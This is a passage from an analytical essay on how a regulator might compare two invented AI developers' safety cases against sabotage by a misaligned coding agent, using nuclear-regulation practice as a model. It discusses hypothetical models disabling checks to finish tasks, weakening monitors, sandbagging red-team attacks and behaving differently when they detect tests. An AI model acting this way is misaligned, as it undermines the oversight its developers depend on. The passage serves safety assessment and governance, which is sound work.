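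| 5. Bound the risk | Bishop and colleagues derived the formula | The 5% limit and all the inputs |
| 6. Look for shared failures | Littlewood and Wright studied them within one safety case | Looking for them across two companies |
| 7. Set expiry conditions | ONR lists events that can reopen an acceptance | The 90-day period and the events for AI |
| 8. Decide and attach conditions | ONR accepts designs with findings still open | Different conditions for two AI developers under one limit |

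### Fixing what both cases are about

Developers A and B and all figures about them are invented, and they are not the A and B of earlier examples. Each wants to let 300 of its own engineers use a new model as a coding agent for 90 days. The agent could change the code of the company's safety tests, monitors and security controls. The threat is sabotage by a misaligned model. A's safety case relies on interpretability, and B's relies on safeguards around the model.

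The regulator begins with one description of the system and its use that both developers must accept. It covers the model's weights, the software that gives it tools and memory, its permissions, and the people who may use it. Each developer then freezes its version of the system, because a safety case based on tests with one set of permissions doesn't cover a system deployed with another.

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case distinguished routes by which a model directly causes severe harm from "precursor" routes, in which it weakens the company's defences and a later model exploits the weakness. Precursor harm suits this comparison because it could happen within 90 days and the company could check for it. The regulator decides that this harm has occurred if the model knowingly weakens a safety test, a monitor or a security control, and the company doesn't find and reverse the change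 within 14 days. Turning off a check just to finish a task counts as knowingly weakening it.

The limit is a 5% chance of this harm over the 90 days. That would be far too high for an event that kills people, but this harm is only a step towards such an event, and a large figure keeps the arithmetic simple.

The regulator must also record which risks it leaves out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that Google DeepMind's risk categories missed combinations, such as a person misusing a misaligned model. Here the regulator excludes the risk of employees deliberately helping the model, so neither developer can later claim that the regulator's approval covers it.

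### Two claims in one form

In its own words, A claims that its model has no aim that would lead it to undermine safety work. B claims that its safeguards would catch the model if it tried. The regulator asks both to restate their claims like this:

*Over 90 days of the agreed use, the chance of the agreed harm is at most y, and our confidence in this is 1 − x.*

Here *y* is the claimed risk and *x* is the doubt about the claim.

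B can do this fairly directly. Its red team made 300 attempts at sabotage in a copy of the company's systems, and the safeguards stopped all of them. B claims that a single attempt would have at most a 2% chance of success. It also promises to withdraw the model the first time it catches an attempt, so a scheming model would get only about one try. B therefore claims a risk of 2% for the whole period.

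A claims that the model has no harmful aims, but the harm is an event, so A needs another step in its argument. A model without harmful aims might still turn off a monitor that was slowing it down. A puts the chance of this at 0.1%. That figure needs separate support, because A's inspection of the model supports only the claim about aims.

The regulator can stop at this step if a claim doesn't cover the harm. If A had claimed only that its model doesn't lie to users, the regulator would have no reason to study the detector. ONR gets the same advantage by examining claims before evidence.

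### Assumptions and counter-cases

A's main assumption is that its detector would find a harmful aim that arose in ordinary training. It also assumes that nobody has trained the model on the detector's output.

The detector found 95% of the faults that a separate team had planted in test models, and it wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless test models. It found nothing in the model that A wants to use. Before the inspection, the regulator's reviewers estimated a 15% chance that the model had a harmful aim. If the detector were as good at finding natural faults as planted ones, the clean result would lower that chance to 0.9%.

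The argument against this assumption is that A's team planted the faults with brief, narrow training, and an aim that developed gradually might look quite different inside the model. The reviewers conclude that the detector would find only 40% of natural aims. At that rate, the same clean result leaves a 10% chance that the model has such an aim, so A's doubt is 10%.

B's argument relies on more people. It assumes that the red team attacked as well as the model could, that the engineers who review alerts will stay as careful as they were during the exercise, and that managers will keep the promise to withdraw the model.

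Chance is a minor problem for B. If the attempts were independent, 300 failures leave only about 0.2% doubt that the true success rate is 2% or lower. But the attempts may have been poor. B used the model itself as an attacker, with human help, and a scheming model might have attacked badly on purpose to make the safeguards look strong. The reviewers add 2.8 percentage points for this and for tired staff, which brings their doubt about B to 3%.

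That figure is generous to B, given how hard it is to show that a red team is better than the model. Real reviewers might well choose a much higher one, and B would then fail.

### Bounding the risk

The regulator puts each developer's figures into the conservative bound, *x* + *y* − *xy*.

| Case | Doubt | Claimed risk | Bound | Within the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as first submitted | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% | No |
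| B | 3% | 2% | 4.9% | Yes |
| A, with a second line of argument | 4% | 0.1% | 4.1% | Yes |

A's first submission fails even though it claims a risk twenty times lower than B's. The regulator tells A that the problem is confidence and asks for a plan to resolve it, much as ONR did with the reactor designers.

A returns with a study of its training records, similar to the incentives sketch Grosse wrote at Anthropic. The study looked for signs that training had rewarded deception or sabotage and found none. The reviewers estimate that such a study would find nothing for 80% of models without a harmful aim and for 30% of models with one. The result lowers the probability that A's model has a harmful aim from 10% to 4%, so A passes.

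This calculation assumes that the study of the records is no more likely to miss an aim when the detector has also missed it. If the study missed 60% of the aims the detector misses, the doubt would fall only to 7.7%, and A would still be over the limit at 7.8%.

Both methods used the same list of behaviours that count as sabotage, which one team at A wrote. A can argue that the methods are otherwise quite different, since one reads activations and the other compares rewards. Because they share the list, the regulator has outsiders write their own and repeat part of each study before it accepts the 4%.

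### Failures that the two cases share

The regulator next asks what could make both developers wrong at once. The most likely cause is that the models detect tests and behave differently during them. A's model may make no harmful plans when it detects an inspection, and B's may attack with less than its full ability when the red team tells it to attack. A's detector and B's safeguards would then both look better than they are.

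Suppose this possibility accounts for two of A's four percentage points of doubt and two of B's three. If both models would behave this way for the same reason, such as having read the same public material about safety tests, the chance that both arguments are wrong is about 2%, compared with 0.12% if the doubts were unrelated.

Neither verdict changes, because the regulator compares each case with the limit separately. But if it approves both, it relies on the same assumption twice, and the companies might have no reason to notice.

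The regulator can give this question to one reviewer for both cases. ONR did something similar in its HPR1000 assessment, where it gave a technical lead to each of 22 topics that affected many disciplines. The reviewer could suppress the internal signs that a model has recognised a test, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and repeat a sample of each developer's tests. A already has the tools for this, while B would have to give the reviewer access to its model's activations. If both models behave worse when they don't suspect a test, both approvals are in doubt.

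### When the approvals expire

ONR's confirmation for the EPR was valid for ten years. Permission for A and B lasts 90 days unless the regulator renews it. Some events should end it sooner. ONR gives three examples of when it may reassess part of an accepted reactor design, and each has a counterpart here.

| What may reopen a reactor acceptance | What reopens A's approval | What reopens B's approval |
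|---|---|---|
| The site is outside the conditions that ONR assumed | More people use the agent, or it gets a new kind of work | The same |
| The designer changes the design in a way that could affect safety | Any further training of the model | Further training, new tools or permissions, a different monitor, or fewer staff reviewing alerts |
| New information appears | The detector misses a planted fault in a blind test, or researchers find a way for models to hide aims from such detectors | Someone finds a way past the safeguards |

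Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a buffer for improvements to the model and requires a new safety case only once the model exceeds that buffer. This works for a claim about capability, but A has no such buffer, because even brief training could change the model's aims or how it represents them. After such training, B might need only to repeat part of its red-team exercise.

### How one changed fact reverses the verdict

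Both cases are now within the limit and therefore adequate, if the reviewers' figures are right. B has very little room for error, because it would fail if its doubt were above about 3.1%, and no reviewer can reliably tell 3.0% from 3.1%. A would fail if its doubt were above 4.9%.

B's claimed risk also depends heavily on its promise to withdraw the model after catching one attempt. Suppose B's managers, facing a deadline, instead fix the weakness and return the model to work after each attempt they catch, until it has made five attempts. If each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6%. B's bound then rises to 12.3%, so B fails.

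The model, the safeguards and the test results are the same as before, but a change in one management decision has reversed the original result, in which B passed and A failed. A reviewer who studied the red team's report in detail but never asked what happens after an alert would have missed that change.

### Equal verdicts with unequal conditions

The regulator gives A and B the same permission but attaches different conditions.

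A must not train the model further without a new inspection, and it must never use the detector's output in training. It must also let an outside team test the detector on models with planted faults that A hasn't seen.

B has to withdraw the model after the first attempt it catches and inform the regulator the same day. An outside team will stage surprise attacks every month, and B must keep as many people reviewing alerts as it had during the red-team exercise.

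Each condition protects an assumption that the regulator relied on for its verdict. B has to pay for a night shift and A doesn't, because a night shift would not support A's argument, which is about the model's aims. B could complain that its conditions cost more, but it can submit a different argument if it finds them too expensive.

Some conditions should apply to both developers. For instance, each could compare its safety code every night with a copy that the model can't reach. If this caught half of the harmful changes in time, even when the developer's main argument was wrong, it would lower B's bound from 4.9% to 3.4% and A's from 4.1% to 2.1%. B would then stay within the limit even with 6% doubt, so the verdict would no longer depend on a difference that reviewers can't detect. Both developers are already under the limit, but a regulator that followed the British nuclear rule would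 still require the measure unless its cost were grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The regulator also has to decide who sets the timing of each condition. After the EPR assessment, ONR set 17 points during construction by which the operator had to resolve particular findings. The operator's own schedule had four such points, and ONR later called the mismatch unhelpful and left the timing to operators. An AI regulator could let A choose when in the 90 days the outside team tests its detector. But it can't let B decide when to withdraw the model, because B's 2% figure is only valid if the model gets no second attempt.
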